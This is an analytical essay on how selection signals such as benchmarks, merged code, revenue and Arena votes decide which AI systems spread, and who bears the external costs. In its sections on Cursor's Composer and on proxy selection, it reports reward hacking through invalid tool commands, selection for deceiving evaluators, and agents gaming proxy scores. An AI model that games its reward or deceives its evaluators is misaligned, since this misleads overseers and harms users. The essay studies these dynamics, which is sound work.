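# Who sets the measures that decide which AI systems spread, and who pays the external costs

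## What selects an AI system, and what counts as an external cost

Companies and hobbyists release new AI systems every week. Some gain users, attract money and become the starting point for later versions, while others drop out of use. The difference often depends on a measure such as a standard test score, the number of accepted code changes, hours of use or revenue. Somebody chose each of these measures, and each leaves things out, including harm to people who neither sell nor use the system. Researchers in computer science, biology and philosophy have begun to treat this sorting as a form of selection and to ask who controls it.

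### One coding agent, from launch to successor

Devin is an AI agent that writes software. A customer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it edits the code, runs it and returns a proposed change. The American company Cognition launched it in March 2024 and advertised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) built from real bug reports. Devin fixed just under 14 per cent of the bugs, which was a record at the time but would be a poor result today. A month later, investors valued the company at $2 billion in a funding round, according to 冯 (2026), in *“全华班”打造的AI程序员，估值480亿美元*. The score was not the only reason for their eagerness, which 冯 also attributes to the founders, who together held five gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

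冯 also mentions a test on real work in which Devin completed three tasks out of 20, and presents this as a very high failure rate. The result is about what one would expect from Devin's 14 per cent benchmark score. That score had put Devin ahead of its rivals, which matters more to an investor than to a customer who needs the tasks finished. So at this first step investors selected the system, using a benchmark result as one of their signals. The engineers who would have to check Devin's code and the people who would depend on the software had no part in the decision.

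The next signal to come into use was whether an agent's changes were merged. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", and merging it means accepting it into the project. The selector is the engineer with authority to accept the change, because a team that keeps merging an agent's changes has a reason to give it more work. When Cognition (2026) announced a new funding round in December, the first growth figure it gave was a 95 per cent rise since September in the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day. Cognition's customers include Citi, Goldman Sachs and the US Navy. The people whose money or records the code handles took no part in the decisions to merge it, and neither did whoever has to maintain it in three years' time.

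Revenue then pays for the successor. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gives run-rate revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $492 million in May 2026 and almost $900 million in September; by December it was over $1.4 billion. The company's valuation in those months was $26 billion, $48 billion and $78 billion. Dina (2026) points out in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that investors paid about 53 times revenue in both May and September, and the December figures give a multiple of roughly 56. Investors seem to have set the valuation almost mechanically from revenue, though three rounds at one company are too few to rule out that they were responding to something else that rose with it.

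The customer who signs the contract may not be the person who uses the product. Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers, and Cognition reports a resulting 30 per cent saving on technology vendors. That figure does not measure whether the engineers' work goes better.

### Terms, and where they come from

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, did most to bring evolutionary language into the debate about AI risk. He argued that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI agents that deceive people and gather power, even if some developers built safe ones. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, took up the idea in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), asking under what conditions AI becomes able to evolve and how people could then govern it. The same year, in *AI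 and Ethics*, Ulrich applied the argument to existing software and proposed that governance should steer its evolution rather than focus on its goals. All three works are warnings, but the question of who sets the measures is narrower and does not depend on those warnings being right.

The *fitness* of a variant of an AI system is how much people or programs keep, copy or build on it, compared with its rivals. Hendrycks defines fitness as a system's degree of propagation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines it as the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. Neither definition measures quality. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which had an advantage for years because some websites required it and Microsoft stopped users from removing it.

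Whether a system is kept, copied or funded depends on a measurable result, called its *fitness signal*. The *selector* is the person or body whose decision, rule or ranking uses that signal to determine which systems survive or spread. Most signals are *proxies*, measures that stand in for what one cares about.

The coding tool Cursor shows how quickly customers' responses can change an AI system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Cursor serves a version of the model to customers, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks the result against its own benchmarks and releases it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose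 by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Those are proxies for whether Composer helped, and during training it learned to exploit gaps in the reward based on them. Cursor's engineers had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so it began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because no penalty followed. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks better than a simulation does, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The first point is persuasive for faults that a user notices within the hour, but the second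 depends entirely on whether the reward does capture what users want.

*User welfare* is how well a user's life or work goes as a result of using the system, as distinct from what the user clicks or says at the moment. Proxies for it can mislead. An edit may stay in the code because it was good or because nobody looked at it again. Cursor reports that a new version of its autocomplete model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The model may have become better at choosing when to interrupt, or it may be sticking to easy lines, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which. For chatbots the common proxy is *engagement*, meaning recorded use such as time spent, messages sent or return visits, and a user's *bond*, or emotional attachment to the chatbot, can raise it. Proxies can mislead living things too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*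 (2026) gives the example of an animal that eats a sweet but poisonous fruit.

### Costs to the user and costs to everyone else

Some of the costs that a signal doesn't measure fall on the user. A programmer loses a day to a bug in code that looked fine when she merged it, or a lonely person spends more hours with a chatbot than is good for him. The "harmful dependencies" that Ulrich fears are also costs to the user. Such losses can be serious, but the user is a party to the transaction and can in principle notice them and leave, which lowers the system's fitness. A better measure of user welfare would capture these losses.

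An *external cost* falls on someone outside the transaction between a system's provider and its user. Suppose a bank merges a coding agent's code, and thieves use a security hole in it to copy the records of customers who had no say in choosing the agent. If the bank compensates the customers, it bears part of the cost itself, and only the rest is external. Ulrich's other worries, the draining of computing resources and the infiltration of market infrastructure, are largely about external costs. Hendrycks makes a similar point when he compares AI evolution to a free market that produces highly successful companies which also pollute.

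Only these costs to outsiders are external costs in the economist's sense, and the difference affects the remedy. Even a perfect record of user welfare would omit the bank's customers. Their losses affect the selector's choice, if at all, through a court, a regulator, or a buyer who cares about them.

Two cases are hard to classify. An engineer whose employer tells her to use Devin is a user, but she did not agree to the purchase and may not be free to stop using it, so she has little power to send a signal by dropping it. Technology vendors that Citi now spends less on have lost income, though they were not party to Citi's contract with Cognition. Economists usually exclude losses that reach outsiders only through prices and lost business from external costs, because someone else gains the same amount. The vendors' loss therefore does not by itself show that Devin has spread too far.

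### The three conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and variants spread at different rates. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to AI.

AI systems vary. Models differ in size, training data and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose). Prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, differ depending on who edits them. Products that use the same model can have different tools, prices and default settings.

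Heredity in AI systems takes several forms. The numbers that make up a trained model can be copied exactly, and a fine-tuned model keeps much of what it started from. Hendrycks, who calls this condition retention, also includes looser forms of inheritance. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and a company that imitates a rival's product passes traits along without copying a file. People pass on prompts by copying and pasting them, and agents pass them on through stored notes. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) among the things that can persist in this way. A product also passes its name and customers, along with its code, to later versions.

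Heredity can also be weak. Harris points out that an advanced AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. We could then infer little about the next version's traits from the success of the current one.

The last condition is differential spread. A model spreads more than its rivals when it has more deployments and derived models, a prompt when it is reused more, and a product when it has more customers. The difference has to depend on the variants' own traits. If one chatbot outgrows another only because its maker bought more advertising, the market has selected makers by budget, regardless of how the chatbots behave.

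Selection also changes *correlated traits*, which nobody rewards or penalises but which go along with a trait under selection. A diagram in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* suggests that controllability could be one of them. Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect whether people could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmark scores, and controllability may fall as ability rises. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have long outplayed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is fair, though a chess program has much less room to act than an agent with access to a company's code.

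### Breeders, ecosystems and adoption

Müller and colleagues distinguish a *breeder setting*, where people choose the selection criteria and control copying, from an *ecosystem setting*, where competition in an open environment determines what persists.

Boudry discusses an example of each. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system for self-improving coding agents, takes an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on SWE-bench and a second set of coding problems. The scores largely determine which agents are used to produce further versions. Boudry classes this as breeding because people picked the tests. In Tierra, the opposite case, small programs copy themselves inside a computer and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, and nobody scores them. Parasitic programs evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites.

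The market in which Devin competes fits neither description neatly. A person makes each decision to merge, subscribe or invest, but nobody sets the criterion for the market as a whole. Boudry sees many breeders, as with medieval crops, while Müller and colleagues see something closer to an ecology. The dispute was still running in July 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered Boudry in *Reply to Boudry*.

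Most of the argument about measures and costs holds whoever is right, because it depends only on selection by adoption. People take up some systems and drop others, and developers build on the ones that did well. Devin's traits can spread without Devin copying itself, because Cognition runs the copies and customers pay for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists selection by the people who deploy and use agents, alongside training, as a source of undesirable behaviour. Self-copying software matters for a stronger claim that people could lose the power to stop the process.

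Human control over how AI systems are bred does not determine whose interests the breeding serves. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), tame AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

### Seven selectors and their signals

| Selector | What it decides | Usual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Which version to release or build on | Benchmark scores, user feedback, comparisons between live versions |
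| Leaderboard operator | What to test and how to rank it | Task scores, sometimes with cost and time per task |
| Platform | What to show, recommend or set as the default | Engagement, acceptance rates |
| Code maintainer | Which changes to merge | Automated tests, a reviewer's judgement |
| User | What to keep using | Apparent usefulness, price, speed, a bond |
| Investor | Which company to fund | Revenue, growth in use |
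| Regulator | What may go on the market, and on what terms | Safety tests, required records, fixed thresholds |

The rows affect one another. Investors who look at revenue are seeing the result of customers' past decisions, and some of those customers will have consulted a leaderboard, so the leaderboard operator's choice of columns can matter a good deal. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists cost and time beside its scores for coding agents. Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A table without the cost column would favour the more expensive system more than this one does.

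Later selectors can also counteract earlier ones. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues observe that a firm may select for docility while platforms later select for engagement or for getting past filters. Users supply much of the evidence without choosing the criterion. Cursor's customers generate the data that shape each new Composer, but Cursor decides that a surviving edit counts in the model's favour.

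Of the seven, only the regulator has a job that ordinarily includes protecting outsiders, and its signals are the least developed. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories and model versions. They also propose that release depend on fixed conditions, including no unsupervised self-deployment, agent variants that the developer can revoke, and shutdown tests set in advance.

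## Theory: when selection by a proxy lowers welfare

Whether people benefit from the AI systems that spread depends on how closely the selectors' signals track human welfare. Biologists can express this relationship exactly, and economists and computer scientists have described several ways it can fail.

### The Price equation

George Price worked as a chemist, a science journalist and a computing specialist before he turned to evolutionary theory and derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. It requires only that we can trace each later item to an earlier one, so it applies to software as well as to animals. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, mentions uses in fields as distant as epidemiology and cosmology. Take *w* as the fitness of a variant of an AI system and *z* as the welfare it gives each user. Then:

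change in mean *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / mean *w*

All averages here weight each variant by its share of users. Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and welfare, is the average product of each variant's difference from mean fitness and its difference from mean welfare. It is positive if variants that spread faster tend to be better for users, and negative if they tend to be worse. Dividing the covariance by mean fitness gives the selection term. The division removes growth that all variants share, because the mix stays the same if every chatbot doubles its users.

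The rest is the transmission term. Δ*z* is the change in the welfare a system gives from one version to the next, within one lineage (a system and the versions that descend from it). E means the average, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to lineages that spread fast. If every system passes to the next round unchanged, the transmission term is zero.

### Two chatbots

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, start with equal market shares. B keeps people talking late into the night, so it grows faster than A but leaves its users worse off.

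| Chatbot | Share before | Fitness | Welfare per user | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.2 | +2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.6 |

A fitness of 1.2 means 100 users become 120 after one round. Mean fitness is 1.5, so A's new share is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.4, and B has the remaining 0.6. Mean user welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

The Price equation gives the same result. A is 0.3 below average fitness and 1.5 above average welfare, while B is 0.3 above average fitness and 1.5 below average welfare. Both products are −0.45, so the covariance is −0.45, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.5 gives a fall of 0.3 in average welfare. The average fell only because the mix shifted towards B. Neither chatbot changed, and users who stayed with the same one were no worse off.

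Judged by growth alone, this is an improvement, because mean fitness rises from 1.5 to 1.56. Mean fitness must rise when variants differ in fitness and pass it on unchanged, which biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. If fitnesses stay the same, B's share relative to A's grows by half in each round, and mean user welfare is slightly below zero after the second round. In a real market the fitnesses would change too. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that, in general, the Price equation alone can't project a trait forward, because the covariance changes and its future values depend on further facts about the population.

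Developers can offset the effect of selection through the transmission term. If B's maker halves the harm before the next round, so that B's users lose 0.5 each instead of 1, that term is +0.3 and mean user welfare stays at 0.5. To do this, the maker must know about the harm and be willing to act on it. If the maker instead makes each version harder to stop using, mean user welfare falls further.

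Now suppose each user of B also harms outsiders by 1, perhaps because B floods other people's inboxes with messages. With outsiders included, A is still worth +2 per user, but B is worth −2. The total per user falls from 0 to −0.4. Users bear 0.3 of that loss and outsiders bear the other 0.1, which even a perfect survey of both chatbots' users would miss.

Harris studied a harder version of the problem, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. He assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a faithful copy of itself. Under these assumptions, if real capability and the ability to deceive human evaluators both add to fitness, selection increases both. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, so that there is no human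 judge to deceive. But an automatic rule can have gaps too, like the one Cursor's Composer exploited when it issued invalid commands to avoid a penalty.

### Goodhart's law

Few selectors would knowingly choose a signal that covaried negatively with their goal. More often, the signal rose and fell with the goal when they chose it and later stopped doing so. The economist Charles Goodhart described such a case in 1975. Central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had reliably tracked it, and the relationship broke down. The popular version of his law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

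Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest is *regressional* Goodhart. An imperfect measure reflects both the goal and noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the noise in a benchmark varies as much as the systems' real quality, and both follow a bell curve, a system that scores 10 points above average will be, on average, only 5 points better than average. The selected system is worse than its score indicates but still better, on average, than one chosen at random, so this mechanism can't by itself explain why selection would lower welfare.

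*Extremal* Goodhart can lower welfare because selection pushes systems into a range where the old relation between the proxy and welfare no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. Something similar could happen with engagement. Among people who use a chatbot for five to thirty minutes a day, longer use may well mean that they find it more helpful, but among those who use it for six hours a day, it may mean the opposite. A company that selects for time spent will end up with more users in the six-hour range.

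*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure instead of just choosing by it. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill until there are so many windmills that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a possible case in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training a language model to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

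In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. Some hospitals in England did this in the 2000s, when the government set targets for emergency waiting times. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that they kept patients waiting in ambulances and put stretchers in hallways to count as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent said they had been. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial effects aside because the models it studied weren't capable of them. Composer's invalid commands are close to an example of adversarial Goodhart.

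A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about, and that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful. The first objection seems historically right to me, but the categories still help locate the problem.

A customer who only chooses among finished products faces the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. A developer who trains a model on the signal adds the causal form, and a model or company that learns to game the signal adds the adversarial form.

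### Effort that nobody rewards

A result in economics related to Goodhart's law concerns the work that a measure leaves out. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain, among other things, why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, that employers can measure only some of them, and that a strong reward for a measurable task draws effort away from the others.

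For example, suppose a developer has 50 hours a week to divide between new features, which raise a benchmark score, and security, which nobody scores. Suppose also that the value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. Spending 25 hours on each gives a total value of 5 + 5 = 10. If only the benchmark counts, the developer spends all 50 hours on features. The value of the features rises from 5 to about 7.1, but total value falls from 10 to about 7.1.

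The American bank Wells Fargo is an extreme example of this. It treated the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship and put intense pressure on staff to raise it. Thomas and Uminsky report that employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent.

In the multitask result, each developer shifts effort in response to the reward, so the effect occurs even if no developer goes out of business. Selection adds to it, because a developer who keeps spending half the week on security loses business to one who doesn't. The result depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If secure code also passed review more often, a reward for merged code would improve security too. An employer who sees the problem can pay a flat wage, but no single buyer or investor can weaken the rewards that a whole market offers.

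### Sensible choices that leave both sides worse off

People who choose AI systems can also harm themselves, even when they understand the choice perfectly. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz imagine two players who each choose an AI agent to negotiate a contract. Player 1 chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Player 2 has the same choice and can also give the agent a tool for looking up market prices, which strengthens Player 2's bargaining position. A strong model increases the gain that the two players divide, but the player who deploys it pays its full cost.

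Four of the eight possible outcomes are enough to show the problem. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2: strong model, no tool | Player 2: cheap model with tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: strong model** | 3.91, 4.23 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **Player 1: cheap model** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 earns more with the cheap model whatever Player 2 does, and Player 2 earns more with the cheap model and the tool whatever Player 1 does. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would have earned more with strong models and no tool, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

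The numbers are invented, and Player 1 is only 0.01 worse off than in the better outcome. Of the eight outcomes, the total is highest (8.47, against 7.80 at the equilibrium) when both sides use cheap models without the tool. So most of the waste in this example comes from the race for bargaining power, and little from cheap models.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game of this kind from records of bargaining between 13 real language models, averaged over dozens of simulated markets. When each side chose its model independently, their combined payoff was about 0.073. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice, would raise it to about 0.095. The models are now old, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the dilemma doesn't arise only from numbers chosen to produce it. Neither game includes outsiders, whose losses would add to those of the players.

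### If the signal keeps following welfare

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the objection that markets often correct themselves. The Price equation is equally compatible with that view. If the two chatbots swap fitnesses, so that A grows at 1.8 and B at 1.2, mean user welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one round.

*The Selfish Machine* gives a reason to expect this. People with foresight can select systems for docility or restraint, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish ones. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each copy of an agent either finishes a task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 per cent. Copies that made the wrong choice leave no descendants, so a population that always pursues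 the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. In the population that grows fastest in the long run, 80 per cent of copies pursue the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, matching how often each is rewarded.

In that model, good conduct survives to the extent that somebody rewards it. The exact 80–20 split depends on every copy facing the same conditions and on failure being total, but the link between reward and survival doesn't. Brennan and colleagues observe that a badly designed environment can teach undesirable behaviour as effectively as a well-designed one teaches desirable behaviour.

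*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) considers the opposite situation, in which helping people directly reduces fitness. AI agents run farms without human control and trade with one another to make beer. Each agent decides how much beer to give to humans and uses the rest to expand. Generous agents therefore expand more slowly and disappear, unless other agents refuse to trade with selfish ones. In a very large population, agents that trade only with those who share and enforce the same rule can resist a few selfish newcomers. In a smaller population with a steady supply of newcomers, these strict enforcers lose most of their trading partners if they fall into a minority, and they die out. Agents that share and exclude others only while they form a large enough majority do better, both in the mathematics and, in part, in simulations with language models. These results require agents to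 see one another's principles before they trade.

Even if a proxy is positively related to welfare today, selecting more strongly on it may not raise welfare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If they occur often enough, pushing the measure further can be useless for the goal or even harmful to it. Harris adds that if welfare is only correlated with fitness and there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, catastrophe remains possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

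### If buyers learn

Users who notice what B does to them can leave. If B loses a third of the users it would otherwise have had, its fitness drops from 1.8 to 1.2, the same as A's, and the covariance is zero. If it loses more than a third, selection raises user welfare. Not every user has to be well informed, but enough of them have to connect the harm with its cause.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that buy machines whose software divides output between goods for people and more machines of the same kind. Buyers who can read the software perfectly pay less for machines that make too many copies of themselves, so firms use fewer of these machines and they disappear. But if buyers have to rely on performance data with any noise, the only stable outcome is that machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing. This happens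 because a machine that makes slightly more copies of itself than normal looks almost normal, and as the excess gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage.

It is surprising that such a tiny imperfection has this effect, but the result depends on the software itself deciding how many copies to make. It also describes where the economy eventually settles, which could take a very long time. Someone choosing between two chatbot subscriptions is in a different position. Still, Ely and Szentes show that giving buyers accurate but imperfect information doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

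Learning also does little for outsiders. If B instead gives its users +3 but lowers outsiders' welfare by 2, while A still gives +2 and doesn't affect outsiders, fully informed buyers will rightly prefer B for themselves. With the original fitnesses, mean user welfare rises from 2.5 to 2.6 in one round, while the total, counting outsiders, falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

### If the selector bears the cost

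A selector who bears the harm has a reason to avoid it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a proxy score, such as by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. This diversion lowers the firm's profit, and market prices limit it further. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. The agents also value profit, so they then divert less.

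Diversion in Pinter's model also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Each investor treats that risk as given, so this part of the cost stays external. Whether firms then invest too much or too little in AI depends on how the sectors of the economy interact. In an economy with one sector, they can invest too much. In an example with two sectors, they invest too little in one of them, because expanding it would raise prices in the other and draw AI capacity there back into useful work.

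Putting a price on harm also doesn't help if those who pay it can't change their behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a small population of agents and charged them for the harm they were expected to cause. Total welfare fell from +262 to −67, and the interactions that went ahead were as harmful as before, because the agents followed fixed scripts. Companion experiments that let agents adapt which interactions they accepted had better results.

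### The missing number

Theory can't determine the sign or size of the covariance between fitness and welfare in real markets. Gardner stresses that the Price equation is true by definition and so makes no prediction about any particular population. He compares it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents.

Price was disappointed with his equation by 1973. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* quotes his complaint to a colleague that it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of a population. The covariance is how steeply fitness rises or falls with welfare, multiplied by how much welfare varies between systems. If all chatbots treat their users about equally well, the covariance will be close to zero even if the market strongly rewards harmful traits. A reassuring figure could then change quickly once somebody launches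 a more harmful product.

The covariance doesn't identify causes either, as Harré (2025) notes in *From Firms to Computation* when he applies the equation to companies that use AI. He splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them, and the two can have opposite signs. For example, a laboratory might consistently keep the better of its own models while the market shifts towards the laboratory whose models do more harm.

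Companies already record most of the data needed to estimate fitness, including users, renewals and revenue. Far fewer people measure welfare for each version of a system, and outsiders' losses would have to be measured on the same scale. Because such data are lacking, Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest plausible values for his one-sector economy. The models' central answers imply little diversion and little added danger from the common risk, while their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and it provides no independent evidence about what happens in the market.

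## What benchmarks measure, who runs them and what they leave out

Developers publish benchmark scores with almost every new AI system they launch, but they rarely measure how the system affects its users' welfare. The scores depend on the tasks, the grading and the rules of entry, and the people who set these often have a stake in the result. In 2026, a family of coding tests and a website where visitors vote between chatbots had a large influence on which systems people adopted.

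### The arena, its voters and its customers

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later operated as LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors write the tasks and grade the answers without pay.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model one number for strength. On the usual scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A, with rating *R*(A), to model B is:

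P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

The ratings below come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's general ranking for the week to 22 November. The last column applies the formula, ignoring ties.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 | 51% |
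| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 | 56% |

The models in the top and bottom rows are 21 places apart, yet voters would still prefer the lower one 44 times in 100. IT之家 warns that the ranking reflects subjective preference and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, but its headline still announces one model's debut in third place and another's in 18th. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing three in every 100,000 votes can be enough to change the order.

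Laboratories still care about these rankings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026).

Companies whose models LMArena ranks also help to fund it. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Google's data-science platform Kaggle and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the project's early funders. The project became a company in April 2025 and in September began selling detailed analyses of how a customer's model fares with voters. The Next Web reports that this service's annualized revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million six months later. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and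 Microsoft among its customers.

When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate every public model by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and to keep the leaderboard free. The revenue gives the company a reason to keep a few large laboratories content, though it doesn't imply that anyone can buy a rank. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said it competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for training. A laboratory that adjusts a model in response to Arena's analyses is learning the tastes of the same voters who will rank that model.

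### Private tests and the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough outside audit of the arena. It analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought that Arena was showing them to visitors too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" sampled live contests on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories. A provider could look at the private scores, release the variant it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished.

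Choosing the highest of many scores raises the expected result even if the model variants are identical. Suppose 27 copies of one model each receive a rating with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 points. The highest rating will on average be about two standard deviations, or 10 points, too high. If the variants instead differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above their average. The 10-point gain disappears when new visitors vote on the released model, but the 40-point gain remains.

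Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. Their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the effect came from a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

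The auditors also ran an experiment on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the experiment is better evidence that ranks are noisy than that private testing gives developers an advantage.

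LMArena has the better argument about luck. It also defends the lasting part of the gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. That holds only if the variant that wins votes is the one that serves people best, and the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in April 2025 casts doubt on this. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version that the public could download. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, also criticised LMArena's first reply to the audit. He thought it did not address the main problem, that a company able to hide its losing variants has an incentive to game the ranking, and the public never sees how those variants did.

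The two sides also disagreed about who receives the data that visitors produce. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. LMArena read them as claiming that open models had received only 8.8 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. Most of this gap comes from how "open" is defined. The audit gave 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and another 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. Together these make 38.6 per cent.

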